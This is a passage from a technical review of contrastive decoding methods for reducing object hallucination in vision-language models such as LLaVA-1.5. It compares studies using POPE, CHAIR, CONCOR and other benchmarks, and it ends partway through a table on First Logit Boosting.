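Other groups have not reproduced a gain of that size. Yin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's greedy score on the adversarial version fell from 81.1% to 80.0% with SID, averaged over the same three collections. Bendre and colleagues found a rise of 0.4 points on MSCOCO, over all three versions combined. The two greedy baselines, 79.1% and 81.1%, differ by more than either replication's estimate of SID's effect. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same model should get almost the same score on the same questions. The prompts, the code or the way of reading the answers must therefore have differed.

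## Whether the subtracted signal tells real objects from hallucinated ones

Two studies from 2026 measured the contrastive adjustment itself, because benchmark scores alone can't settle whether SID or AvisC helps. If the subtraction works as intended, the adjustment should favour objects that are in the picture over objects that aren't. Bendre and colleagues checked for this in yes-or-no questions and captions, and concluded that it doesn't happen. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with their CONCOR benchmark, and found the effect in three of the four methods they tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

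### The push on yes-or-no answers

Bendre and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B the 9,000 MSCOCO questions in POPE, using greedy decoding and α = 1. For each question they computed the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", which is the log-odds of "Yes". They read this number after every layer of the network by passing the unfinished internal state through the model's own output step, a technique known as the logit lens. The full view's log-odds minus the degraded view's log-odds gives the push towards "Yes" at layer ℓ:

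$$\Delta_\ell = \big(z^{\text{Yes}}_{\text{full}} - z^{\text{No}}_{\text{full}}\big)_\ell - \big(z^{\text{Yes}}_{\text{deg}} - z^{\text{No}}_{\text{deg}}\big)_\ell$$

At the last layer, this is the amount that the subtraction adds to the log-odds of the final answer.

They then compared two groups of "Yes" answers: about 260 hallucinations, where the object was absent, and 3,453 correct answers. A good correction would push the hallucinations towards "No" and leave the correct answers alone. The selectivity score is the probability that the subtraction pushes a randomly chosen hallucination further from "Yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 1 would mean perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. These are the results at the last layer:

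| Method | Selectivity | Average push, hallucinations | Average push, correct answers | Hallucinations pushed towards "Yes" | Object presence readable from degraded view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% | 0.777 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% | 0.940 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% | 0.799 |

VCD's subtracted signal doesn't reliably separate real objects from hallucinated ones, since the margin of error on its score (0.49 to 0.55) includes chance. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "Yes", and a larger α would push them further still. This fits the finding by Yin and colleagues that the model mostly answers "No" when given the noisy image.

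SID scores clearly above chance, but only because it pushes hallucinations towards "Yes" less than it pushes correct answers. ICD is the only method that pushes hallucinations towards "No" on average. Its push of 0.17 is tiny compared with the median lead of 3.16 for "Yes", and it pushes correct answers by nearly the same amount.

The last column of the table suggests a reason, which is that the subtraction cancels whatever evidence both views share. Bendre and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from the model's internal state whether the object was in the picture. On the same scale as the selectivity score, a probe reached 0.96 at the eighth layer with the clean picture. Probes reached 0.78 to 0.80 on the degraded views of VCD and SID, and 0.94 on ICD's view, which contains the undamaged picture.

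That can't be the whole explanation, because the noise did remove a good part of the evidence and VCD's adjustment still doesn't distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones. The probes also had an advantage because they learned from thousands of labelled examples and could use the entire internal state, while the subtraction uses only the final scores from the two views.

The timing within the network is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A probe could recognise hallucinations by layer 12, when VCD's average push on them was still close to zero. The push grew to 17.9 at layer 19, and later layers reduced it to 3.3. Bendre and colleagues note that a late push could still be informed.

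### An oracle, label errors and a single constant

A selectivity score near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect selectivity. To check, Bendre and colleagues used a probe's estimates to build an "oracle" push, which lowers "Yes" most where the object is probably absent. This push scored about 0.89. They also mixed small amounts of a selective push into each method's own push. The test could detect a selective push 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' own pushes.

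The scores probably understate SID's selectivity, however, because some of the "hallucinations" are real objects that MSCOCO's annotators missed. Neuhaus and Hein found a 1.7% error rate in POPE's "no" labels, which comes to about 77 of the 4,500 questions here. *DASH* (2025) describes the same problem with PaliGemma. Only 137 of its "Yes" answers to these questions were wrong according to the official labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong or unclear. If LLaVA-1.5 correctly said "Yes" to all 77 mislabelled questions, they make up 30% of its supposed hallucinations. Removing them would raise SID's selectivity to about 0.77 but VCD's only to 0.53, assuming that the subtraction treats them like other correct answers.

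Bendre and colleagues also stress that whether an answer is a hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in any method's push. That figure has to be low because only 7% of the "Yes" answers are hallucinations. If the two groups were the same size, SID's figure would be roughly 11% with the same degree of separation.

The selectivity score also misses the main way VCD affects accuracy, which is by turning "No" answers into "Yes". The score covers only answers that were already "Yes", and a push towards "Yes" leaves those unchanged. VCD raised the share of "Yes" answers from 41.2% to 48.2%, while accuracy slipped from 85.5% to 85.0%. If nearly all the changes were from "No" to "Yes", about 295 of them were right and 335 were wrong.

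Another control covers these answers as well. It replaces each question's own push with one constant for all 9,000 questions, which can't contain any information about a particular picture. The table gives accuracy on POPE:

| Method | Greedy, no subtraction | With the method | With the method's average push as a constant | With the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.5% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
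| ICD | 85.5% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| SID | 85.5% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 86.9% |

Replacing each question's push with the method's average improved accuracy for VCD and SID, so the variation from question to question lowered their accuracy overall. The best constant, which adds about 0.85 to the log-odds of "Yes", beat every method. But Bendre and colleagues chose that constant using the same questions they tested it on, and they ran the contrastive methods with default settings. A fairer comparison would also give SID a tuned constant. The comparison with each method's average doesn't have this problem.

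SID's push averaged +0.63 over all questions and about +3.0 on "Yes" answers, so it must have been about −1.0 on "No" answers. On average, then, SID strengthens whichever answer the model already favored, and also adds a lean towards "Yes". This sharpening may explain SID's selectivity, because hallucinated answers are probably less confident before the push and would get a smaller one.

How strongly a model leans towards "Yes" can depend on arbitrary details of the degraded view. AvisC normally sets most image tokens to zero. When Woo and colleagues set them to one instead, LLaVA-1.5 said "Yes" to 97% of the objects that were present, up from 88%, but its precision fell from 88% to 72%.

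### The adjustment in captions

For captions, Bendre and colleagues tested VCD, ICD and SID on LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. At every step, they picked out the tokens that name an object from the ten highest-scoring ones. Among the objects that appeared in the final captions, every method raised the logits of hallucinated objects more often than it lowered them. For example, VCD on LLaVA-1.5 raised the logits of 61% of the real objects and 67% of the hallucinated ones. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the adjustment carries no signal about hallucination.

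But the sign of an adjustment doesn't show which token gains on its rivals, so comparing average adjustments is more informative. The table shows how much more real objects gained than hallucinated ones. The figures come from Bendre and colleagues' published averages for all object names in the top ten, whether or not the model went on to write them:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
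|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| ICD | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| SID | +0.70 | +0.34 | +0.66 |

VCD and ICD barely distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones, while SID favours real objects on all three models. This isn't conclusive, because the averages pool tokens from different steps, and the subtraction matters only between tokens that compete at the same step. Still, the result agrees with SID's above-chance selectivity on POPE.

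In a final control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the adjustment with random numbers that had a similar average and spread, while keeping the plausibility cutoff. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S was 57.2 with VCD and 51.4 with the matching noise. The scores were nearly the same for SID, at 51.8 with the method and 51.5 with the noise.

Random noise did clearly better than VCD's adjustment, which is strong evidence against VCD. The test is less decisive for SID. Sampling with the cutoff alone scored 53.4, and random noise shouldn't improve a caption, so differences of about two points on 500 images are probably chance. SID may favour real objects slightly, but the benefit is too small to show up in this test.

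### Real and absent objects as rival options

Chen and colleagues designed CONCOR so that the lean towards "Yes", the cutoff and earlier words would not affect the measurement. Each of its 2,000 MSCOCO photographs comes with five options, one real object and four absent ones. One of the absent objects is strongly associated with something in the picture, one fits the scene as a whole, one is as unrelated as possible, and one is random. In one photograph the real object is a backpack, and the wrong options are a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink. About 90% of MSCOCO photographs with a backpack also contain a person, so a model that guessed from its prior would probably choose "person".

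The model answers with a letter from A to E. Chen and colleagues record both views' logits for the five letters before any cutoff, and average over five arrangements of the options so that a preference for one letter cancels out. Their "contrastive grounding margin" is the real option's adjustment minus the average adjustment of the four wrong options:

$$M = \Delta_{\text{real}} - \tfrac14 \sum_{h} \Delta_h$$

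A positive margin means that the subtraction helps the real object against the average wrong option. For accuracy, the model samples one answer for each of the five arrangements and must get at least three right. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with α = 1 except in the last column:

| Method | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy | Accuracy at α = 3 |
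|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | – | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | +0.39 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | +1.28 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | +3.25 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Raising α from 1 to 3 triples every adjustment without changing its direction. ICD and AvisC, whose margins are positive on more than 90% of the questions, improved further. SID lost 4.3 points even though its average margin is three times ICD's. Its adjustment points the wrong way on a quarter of the questions, and a larger α also magnifies those errors. How consistently the adjustment points the right way therefore seems to matter more than its average size when choosing α.

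The margin is an imperfect guide to accuracy because it averages over four wrong options, some as implausible as the zebra, while the answer depends mostly on the most plausible one. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, VCD lowered accuracy despite a positive average margin of 0.18.

### Other models and free descriptions

Accuracy on the same questions varied a great deal between models:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
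|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 71.1% | 87.2% | 47.2% | 21.8% |
| VCD | 69.2% | 85.1% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| ICD | 77.5% | 87.7% | 41.7% | 12.8% |
| SID | 81.5% | 93.0% | 50.1% | 31.6% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 91.0% | 71.3% | 39.8% |

ICD helps the LLaVA models but hurts both versions of InstructBLIP, where its average margin is negative. This is surprising, because Wang and colleagues designed ICD for models like InstructBLIP and reported that it raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE from 80.7% to 86.4%. Their baseline is the figure Leng and colleagues published for sampling, so reduced randomness could account for much of that gain. CONCOR's formula also differs from theirs, because it uses the standard weights of 1 + α and −α for every method.

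InstructBLIP-13B's results deserve little weight, since the model evidently did poorly on lettered options even without subtraction. The reversal is more convincing on the 7B version, where it also appeared in a smaller test of 200 photographs, each with two to four real objects among the options. In that test, ICD lowered InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy from 87% to 82% and raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 88% to 91%.

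On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues got the same ranking of the four methods by margin with two other photo collections, and again after they deleted 10% or 20% of the object annotations to simulate missing labels.

A large margin in multiple choice did not lead to better free descriptions. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the images in AMBER, another hallucination benchmark. Without subtraction, 46.4% of the descriptions contained a hallucination. SID lowered this to 39.0% and ICD to 40.2%, VCD left it at 46.4%, and AvisC, which has the largest margin, raised it to 48.0%. Woo and colleagues had reported that AvisC lowered the rate on the same benchmark from 31.0% to 25.6%. They limited descriptions to 64 tokens, while Chen and colleagues allowed 256.

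Chen and colleagues attribute AvisC's poor result to the words it writes before naming an object. When the ordinary model continued from AvisC's openings, its hallucination rate was 23.3%, compared with 21.3% from its own. A second experiment suggests how wording could have this effect. They gave the model either a neutral opening or one full of adjectives and colours, with no extra objects in either. The descriptive opening raised the share of continuations with a hallucinated object from 20% to 32%, at equal length. The share of object mentions that were false barely changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%, so the descriptive opening mainly led the model to name more objects.

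### How much of CONCOR's gain could be sharpening

CONCOR's accuracy figures come from sampling at a temperature of 1, without a greedy baseline, so some of the gains could come from reduced randomness. This is an inference from the published numbers, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

AvisC is the most likely case. On the questions it corrected, the other wrong options gained 14.5 logits, close to the 17.4 for the real object and 16.2 for its strongest rival. Such large, similar gains suggest that the degraded view gave all the letters low scores that differed much less than the full view's scores. This matches the near 50:50 answers that Woo and colleagues saw on yes-or-no questions. The subtraction would then amount to a temperature of 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.25 at α = 3, and accuracy would probably rise with α, as it did for AvisC.

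Lowering the sampling temperature could easily produce a gain as large as AvisC's at α = 1. Suppose the model gives the right letter a probability of 62% in every arrangement and a single rival the other 38%. Sampling then gets at least three of the five arrangements right 72% of the time, close to the actual baseline of 71.1%. Halving the temperature raises the right letter's probability to 73% and the score to 87%, a larger gain than AvisC's. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the example shows only that a gain of this size is possible.

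Sharpening would also explain AvisC's margin. It produces a positive margin wherever the real object already scores higher than the average wrong option under the full view, which could well be true of 98% of the questions. Chen and colleagues also varied how they chose the wrong options, and AvisC's margin was 3.8 with random objects but only 3.0 with objects that fit the scene. Cancelling a prior should produce the reverse pattern, since it should help most against objects that the scene suggests. Sharpening penalises implausible options most, so it would produce a larger margin with random objects. ICD's small, consistent adjustments and its improvement at α = 3 also fit this explanation.

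Some of the results are harder to explain by sharpening. Sharpening never changes which option ranks first, so it probably did not cause SID's loss of accuracy at α = 3. If AvisC only sharpened, it should also have reduced hallucination in the sampled AMBER descriptions. The output distribution from its degraded view may be nearly flat for short answers but not partway through a description, where the earlier words already favour certain continuations. Running CONCOR with greedy decoding would show how much of each gain does not depend on sharpening.

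### Where the two studies agree

Both studies find that VCD's adjustment barely distinguishes real objects from hallucinated ones. They reach opposite conclusions about ICD and SID, but their measurements are closer than those conclusions suggest. The table shows how much the subtraction favours real objects over hallucinated ones on LLaVA-1.5-7B, in logits at α = 1. The POPE column is the average adjustment to correct "Yes" answers minus the average adjustment to hallucinated ones.

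| Method | POPE | Captions, top ten candidates | CONCOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +0.28 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| ICD | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| SID | +1.50 | +0.70 | +1.28 |

SID favours real objects in all three settings, but Bendre and colleagues count it as a failure because it also pushes hallucinated answers towards "Yes". In a multiple-choice question, a push shared by all the options cancels out, leaving only their differences. SID's signal may therefore be at least partly genuine, but more useful for choosing between objects than for deciding whether a single object is there.

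For ICD, the choice between sampling and greedy decoding probably matters more. A difference of 0.4 logits is enough to change a fair number of sampled choices between close options, but it would seldom change a greedy answer that typically leads by more than 3 logits.

CONCOR's format also leaves out much of what the subtraction is meant to correct. The model picks a letter, so its answer is hardly affected by which words usually follow others, such as "dog" after "a man walking his". Captions are affected by these word patterns, and SID's advantage for real objects was about half as large in captions as in CONCOR.

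### The contrast as a hallucination detector

If the difference between the views carries information about hallucination, it should also help find hallucinated words after the model has written them. Zhao and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5's captions, using CHAIR to label the hallucinated words. For each token, they measured the contrast between its log-probability with the image and with the image features set to zero. Low contrast identified hallucinated tokens with a score of 0.588 on 50 photographs and 0.574 on 100, on the same scale as the selectivity score. A caption's average contrast did not help identify which captions contained a hallucination (0.464).

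The contrast gives a weak signal of hallucination. Among the tenth of tokens with the lowest contrast, 1.6% were hallucinated, compared with 0.4% in the second-highest tenth. Zhao and colleagues argue that the contrast is better than two ordinary measures of uncertainty, entropy and the top token's probability, which scored 0.380 and 0.401. But because both scores are well below 0.5, reversing the predictions would raise them to 0.620 and 0.599, slightly better than the contrast.

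The choice of comparison group makes these scores hard to interpret. The 100 captions contained 115 hallucinated tokens and 9,282 "grounded" ones, which must include nearly all the remaining words, even articles and prepositions. The picture has little influence on such words, so they lower the comparison group's average contrast. Comparing hallucinated objects only with correctly named objects would be a better test.

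The signal also fades as the caption grows. On 30 photographs, LLaVA-1.5's average contrast fell from 0.39 in the first half of the caption to 0.07 in the second, and Shikra's fell from 1.13 to 0.41. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports a related trend in captions written with VCD, ICD and M3ID. As the text got longer, the average logit of real objects fell and that of hallucinated objects rose. This happened even with M3ID, whose amplification weight increases with caption length to counter this problem.

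Zhao and colleagues compared their method, SAFE, which penalises tokens with a low contrast, with beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. SAFE lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 56.2 to 53.0, but also shortened the captions from an average of 102.6 to 95.3. Dividing each score by the average length gives 0.55 for beam search and 0.56 for SAFE, although SAFE does slightly better on the paper's own length-adjusted scores, with 0.60 against 0.62 for beam search.

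On POPE, SAFE raised accuracy from 86.7% to 89.0% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and lowered it from 83.6% to 82.6% when they were adversarial. Recall rose from 76% to 82% in both cases, and precision fell. A general shift towards "Yes" would produce the same pattern.

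## Useful priors lost in the subtraction, and methods designed to keep them

A model that describes a picture needs its prior for almost every word. It relies on grammar to put a noun after "a red", on common sense to recognise the small grey shape beside a keyboard as a computer mouse, and on world knowledge to name a famous bridge. Some questions can't be answered from the picture alone. For one item in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the model has to decide whether three pictured objects are all shiny, all slippery or all opaque. It can identify the objects from the picture, but it needs prior knowledge to tell which of them are slippery.

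The subtraction penalises useful and misleading priors alike, as the example of the two bananas showed. In the earlier example of "a man walking his", the degraded view's single logit for "dog" combines the grammar of the sentence, the fact that people walk dogs, and patterns the model learned from other captions, so the subtraction can't remove one without the others.

When an answer depends on knowledge, the model should score it about equally with the clean and noisy pictures, so any difference in the scores may be an accident of the noise. If the noisy picture happens to favour the right answer more strongly than the clean one does, the subtraction can reverse that answer's narrow lead and produce one that the picture never supported. The plausibility cutoff doesn't prevent this, because a rival with a close score passes it.

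### Costs in captions and general questions

*ClearSight* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) measured these drawbacks on LLaVA-1.5, using greedy decoding throughout. Besides ScienceQA, it used NoCaps, in which the model writes one-sentence captions for photographs. Many of the photographs show objects outside the MSCOCO categories. The captions are scored with CIDEr, which measures how much wording they share with human-written captions.

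| Decoding | ScienceQA, 7B | ScienceQA, 13B | NoCaps CIDEr, 7B | NoCaps CIDEr, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68.0% | 71.6% | 78.7 | 82.6 |
| VCD | 64.5% | 70.0% | 65.7 | 68.9 |
| ICD | 62.4% | 69.2% | 62.3 | 60.3 |

VCD lowers CIDEr by about 17% for both models. The text of *ClearSight* also gives figures of 18%, 19% and 45%, which don't match its table.

Yin and colleagues attribute the lower caption scores to a loss of coherence, but CIDEr can't establish that, because a fluent caption also scores badly if it uses unusual words or is too long. VCD multiplied the 7B model's time per caption by 2.4 and its time per ScienceQA answer, which is a single letter, by 2.1. The larger slowdown on captions hints that VCD made them slightly longer, though Yin and colleagues don't report caption lengths.

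A more direct test showed little damage to the language. In *RITUAL*, Woo, Jang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo rate 500 captions for grammar and fluency on a scale of 1 to 10. VCD and ordinary sampling both scored 9.80 for grammar, while VCD scored 9.35 for fluency and ordinary sampling scored 9.43. VCD's captions are evidently still well formed, so the CIDEr loss probably comes from their content and phrasing.

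An example in *ClearSight* shows how the content can get worse. Given a photograph of purple fruit cut open in a wooden bowl, ordinary decoding produced passion fruit, while VCD produced apples, oranges, bananas and grapes. One would expect those fruits from a model that hadn't seen the picture, so here the subtraction made the output look more like the prior.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, tested VCD on four general benchmarks, also with LLaVA-1.5. It lowered the score on SEED-Bench, a broad test of image understanding, from 58.6% to 57.0%. Scores also fell from 27.9% to 27.0% on MathVista, which tests mathematics in pictures, and from 34.6% to 33.1% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions. On MMStar the score rose from 30.2% to 31.3%. MMStar's makers selected questions that can't be answered without the picture, so this is roughly what one would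 expect if VCD discards useful knowledge, but differences this small could easily be chance.

Chen and colleagues also give examples of SEED-Bench questions that the model answered correctly until they added VCD. The examples are not a count, but the net loss implies that VCD changed at least 16 of every 1,000 answers from right to wrong, and more if it corrected any.

Random sampling might account for some of this loss. They use greedy decoding for their own method, but the VCD scores they list for POPE match the ones Leng and colleagues published for sampling. If they also sampled VCD's answers on the general benchmarks, the comparison there is unfair too. This problem doesn't affect the ScienceQA losses or the fall in the greedy MME cognition score described earlier.

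### Pictures that contradict the prior

The subtraction should help when a picture contradicts the prior, as a black banana does. With the invented numbers used earlier, sampling at α = 1 makes the right answer 43 percentage points more likely for the black banana and 9 points less likely for the yellow one. At those rates, the subtraction would help overall only if more than about 17% of pictures contradicted the prior. POPE and CHAIR use ordinary photographs, in which the prior is usually right, so they can't measure this trade-off well.

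*VLind-Bench* (2024) tests such cases with both factual pictures and counterfactual ones, in which something differs from the real world. A model that relies on its prior will judge statements about a counterfactual picture as if it showed the real world.

But a wrong answer can have other causes. The model may not have learned the usual fact, or may fail to recognise what the picture shows. It may also have a "commonsense bias", a tendency to avoid contradicting common sense that appears even in text-only models. The benchmark therefore tests for these problems separately and accounts for the results when measuring language priors.

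These controls would help judge contrastive decoding. Both scores are needed because a method that simply made a model answer against its priors would do better on counterfactual pictures and worse on factual ones, without making better use of either kind.

The closest available result for VCD comes from HallusionBench, which combines visual illusions with pictures designed to conflict with a model's priors. In tests by Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 scored 39.2% without subtraction and 39.0% with VCD. Subtracting the model's output for a randomly chosen picture lowered the score to 37.0%. Neither result shows the benefit the theory predicts, though losses on other questions could have offset a gain on altered pictures in the overall score.

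That is thin evidence on the most relevant question, and the results for the other methods below add little because they come mainly from everyday photographs. A direct test would run VCD on VLind-Bench with greedy decoding and report the factual and counterfactual scores side by side. In text, the comparable test is NQ-Swap, where the subtraction produced its largest gains.

### Learning the degraded view from real mistakes

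Chen and colleagues think noise poorly imitates what makes models hallucinate. Their method, decoupling contrastive decoding, keeps the subtraction but learns the degraded view from preference data, in which each picture and question comes with a good response and a hallucinated one.

The method makes two copies of the alignment network, which translates image features for the language model. It trains one copy on the good responses and the other on the hallucinated ones, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The second copy, $g_{\text{neg}}$, minimises

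$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p\big(y_{\text{hallucinated}} \mid x,\, g_{\text{neg}}(v)\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is the question and $v$ the picture. This makes the hallucinated response as probable as possible given the undamaged picture. During decoding, the first copy supplies the full view and the second the degraded view, and the usual formula combines them. A simpler version trains only the second copy. These are its results with BPO, one of four preference datasets they tried. GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers in MM-Vet.

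| Degraded view | SEED-Bench | MM-Vet | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.7 | 39.2 |
| Noisy picture | 57.0 | 24.4 | 39.0 |
| Random other picture | 57.4 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| Learned from hallucinations | 58.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 |

The learned view avoids the loss on SEED-Bench and improves MM-Vet by a large margin. But the MM-Vet gain depends on the training data, since scores with the other three datasets were only 25.1 to 26.1. Much of the gain may come from the data, because direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model towards preferred responses, reached 29.7 with the same BPO data and no subtraction. Unlike the learned view, though, DPO lowered the SEED-Bench score, to 54.5. On adversarial POPE, the learned view scored 83.7%, barely above the 83.5% without it.

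This method doesn't have to assume that priors cause hallucinations, because the second copy learns whatever mistakes its training responses contain, including misread images. But BPO's bad responses came from distorting the model's image input, so the best-performing version still depends indirectly on distorted images.

### Subtracting an unrelated picture

*Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the prior the most fundamental cause of hallucination. The paper argues that because the prior comes from the language model, it should stay the same whatever the image. A different image would then reveal the prior without containing evidence about the original.

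One test measured how much evidence the older methods, VCD and ICD, leave in their degraded views. LLaVA-1.5 described pictures from those views alone, and another model picked out the words that correctly described the original picture. More than 30% of the correct words in the normal descriptions also appeared in the descriptions from VCD's and ICD's degraded views. With an unrelated picture instead of a degraded view, the overlap was about 0.1%.

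For each photograph, the method searches about 40,000 MSCOCO pictures for the least similar one, and uses it for the degraded view. At each token, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two views' predictions. If the divergence is at most 0.0001, the method treats the token as an "essential" prior, such as grammar, and decodes normally. Otherwise it subtracts with

$$\alpha = 1 - \log_{10}(\text{JSD}), \qquad \text{limited to between 1 and 3.}$$

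The threshold protects very little, because the subtraction was already nearly harmless at tokens with a divergence of 0.0001. At that divergence, the two views' probabilities typically differ by only about 3%, so even α = 3 would change a token's lead by around 0.1.

Above the threshold, α increases as the views become more alike, the opposite of AdaCAD's rule for text. With the earlier banana logits, α is 2.1 for the black banana and reaches its maximum of 3 for the yellow one, where the prior is correct. At α = 3, "green" scores higher than "yellow". The rule therefore preserves grammar but can still override a correct prior about colour.

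In the published results, CHAIR-S for long captions from LLaVA-1.5 fell from 54.6 to 43.8, while the share of real objects mentioned rose from 72.6% to 75.0% and the average length barely changed. Using a random picture gave a CHAIR-S of 46.6, almost as good as using the least similar one, but removing the picture gave no improvement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a missing image disturbs a model trained to expect one.

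All of these results use sampling, without a greedy baseline. *First Logit Boosting*, whose method is described below, reports one for the same model on AMBER. Its sampling baseline is almost identical to that of Zhao and colleagues, with hallucinations in 48.9% of descriptions compared with 47.7%. Greedy decoding alone lowered the rate to 32.4%, slightly below the 34.8% that cross-image decoding achieved with sampling. However, cross-image decoding mentioned more of the real objects, 52.7% compared with 50.5% for greedy decoding.

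The gain is also smaller on newer models. CHAIR-S for Qwen2.5-VL fell only from 41.2 to 39.4. In the tests by Bendre and colleagues described earlier, switching that model from sampling to greedy decoding lowered CHAIR-S by more than eight points.

### Strengthening attention to the image

*ClearSight* proposes a method that leaves the prior intact. Yin and colleagues still think that models rely too heavily on language, but argue that this is because they attend too little to the image. They traced which connections inside LLaVA-1.5 most affected its answers, and found that information passes from the image tokens to the text mainly between the 8th and 15th layers. In those layers, the text tokens attended much less to the image than to the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede every conversation.

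Their method, visual amplification fusion, changes the attention scores before the softmax turns them into attention weights. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score that text token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$. In the middle layers, the method replaces it with

$$s'_{ij} = \begin{cases}(1+a)\,s_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ belongs to the image}\\ (1-b)\,s_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ belongs to the system prompt}\end{cases}$$

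with $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.1$. The change applies only to the half of the attention heads (parallel attention units within a layer) that already attend most to the image. Applying it to every head made almost no difference on POPE but lowered the 7B model's CIDEr score from 78.8 to 76.4. One oddity is that these scores can be negative. Multiplying a negative score by 1.15 makes it more negative, which reduces attention to that part of the image.

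Without a second pass, a POPE answer took 0.116 seconds, compared with 0.111 for ordinary decoding and 0.210 for VCD. The losses in general ability also disappeared. The 7B model scored 68.5% on ScienceQA and 78.8 on NoCaps, both about the same as with greedy decoding.

With greedy decoding as the baseline, average accuracy on adversarial POPE rose from 77.6% to 80.1%. The precision and recall figures show that this was not a general shift towards "Yes" or "No":

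| POPE questions | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 81.5% → 86.2% | 5.0% → 6.6% |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 87.7% → 86.6% | 39.8% → 32.2% |
| GQA, adversarial | 89.3% → 88.0% | 37.2% → 28.7% |

The method moved answers towards "Yes" on MSCOCO, where the model answers "No" too often, and towards "No" on the other two collections. Adding one constant to the log-odds of "Yes" could not move answers in both directions, so this result is better evidence that the model uses the image better than any of VCD's results on POPE.

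The tables in *ClearSight* contain some errors, though. The method's MSCOCO recall is 86.2% on two versions of the test and 78.9% on the third, although all three cover the same present objects. The paper also reports a 0.5-point gain for VCD on the adversarial questions, but its detailed results imply a 1-point loss. It reports no CHAIR scores, so the method's effect on hallucination in free captions remains open.

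### Adding a second view

RITUAL rejects the assumption behind the subtraction more openly. Woo and colleagues propose that hallucinations may come from the visual input itself, for example when the model misreads an object at one angle or scale. They therefore run the model on a second version of the picture, which they have randomly flipped, rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured, and add its prediction to the original one:

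$$p_{\text{original}} + \alpha\, p_{\text{transformed}}, \qquad \alpha = 3.$$

If the model misreads only one version of the picture, its prediction from the other version can outweigh the error. Priors that both versions support keep their influence, whether they are right or wrong.

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 84.1% to 88.9% on POPE's random MSCOCO questions and from 76.2% to 78.8% on the adversarial ones. CHAIR-S for short descriptions fell from 26.2 to 20.6. All the transformations, including turning the picture upside down, worked about equally well on the random questions, with accuracies between 88.5% and 89.5%.

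On other tasks the choice of transformation matters. Cropping lowered the MME score for counting from 140 to 123, since it can cut objects out, and changing the colours lowered the colour score from 160 to 143. A second version, RITUAL+, has the model choose the transformation that suits the question. It needs three passes, which raises the time per token from 22 to 69 milliseconds.

The baseline is sampling, as with most methods for images. The printed formula adds probabilities, but elsewhere Woo and colleagues describe α as weighting logits. If they added logits, the weights would sum to 4, as in MAD, and would sharpen the predictions as much as MAD does when the views agree. They also apply the plausibility cutoff in every run that modifies the distribution.

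One of their own experiments points to reduced randomness as a likely explanation. Sampling alone gave an F1 of 84.4. Adding the prediction from a lightly noised picture raised it to about 89, and VCD, which subtracts the prediction from a heavily noised picture, raised it to 85.8. Although the amounts of noise differ, adding and subtracting a noisy view are unlikely to fix the same fault in the model, but both could make sampling less random.

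Woo and colleagues give no greedy baseline. The closest substitute is OPERA, a beam-search method with its own penalty against hallucination. It scored 81.1% on the adversarial questions, compared with 79.4% for RITUAL+. Combining RITUAL with a much weaker form of VCD raised accuracy on the random questions by only 0.2 points.

### Reusing the first token's logits

*First Logit Boosting* addresses the same fading of the image's influence as M3ID, and it too assumes that language priors take over as the text grows. The first token comes directly after the prompt, before any of the caption exists, so its logits should reflect the picture most faithfully. The method stores these logits, $z_1$, and adds them again at every later token $t$:

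$$z_t + w_t\, z_1, \qquad w_t = 0.3\,\big(1 - e^{-0.05\,t}\big).$$

The weight is about 0.12 at the tenth token and 0.28 at the fiftieth. If the first set of logits favours "man" over "woman", that preference persists through the whole caption. There is no second pass, and the plausibility cutoff removes tokens that don't fit the current position.

These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, all with greedy decoding:

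| Decoding | Object mentions that are false | Real objects mentioned | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
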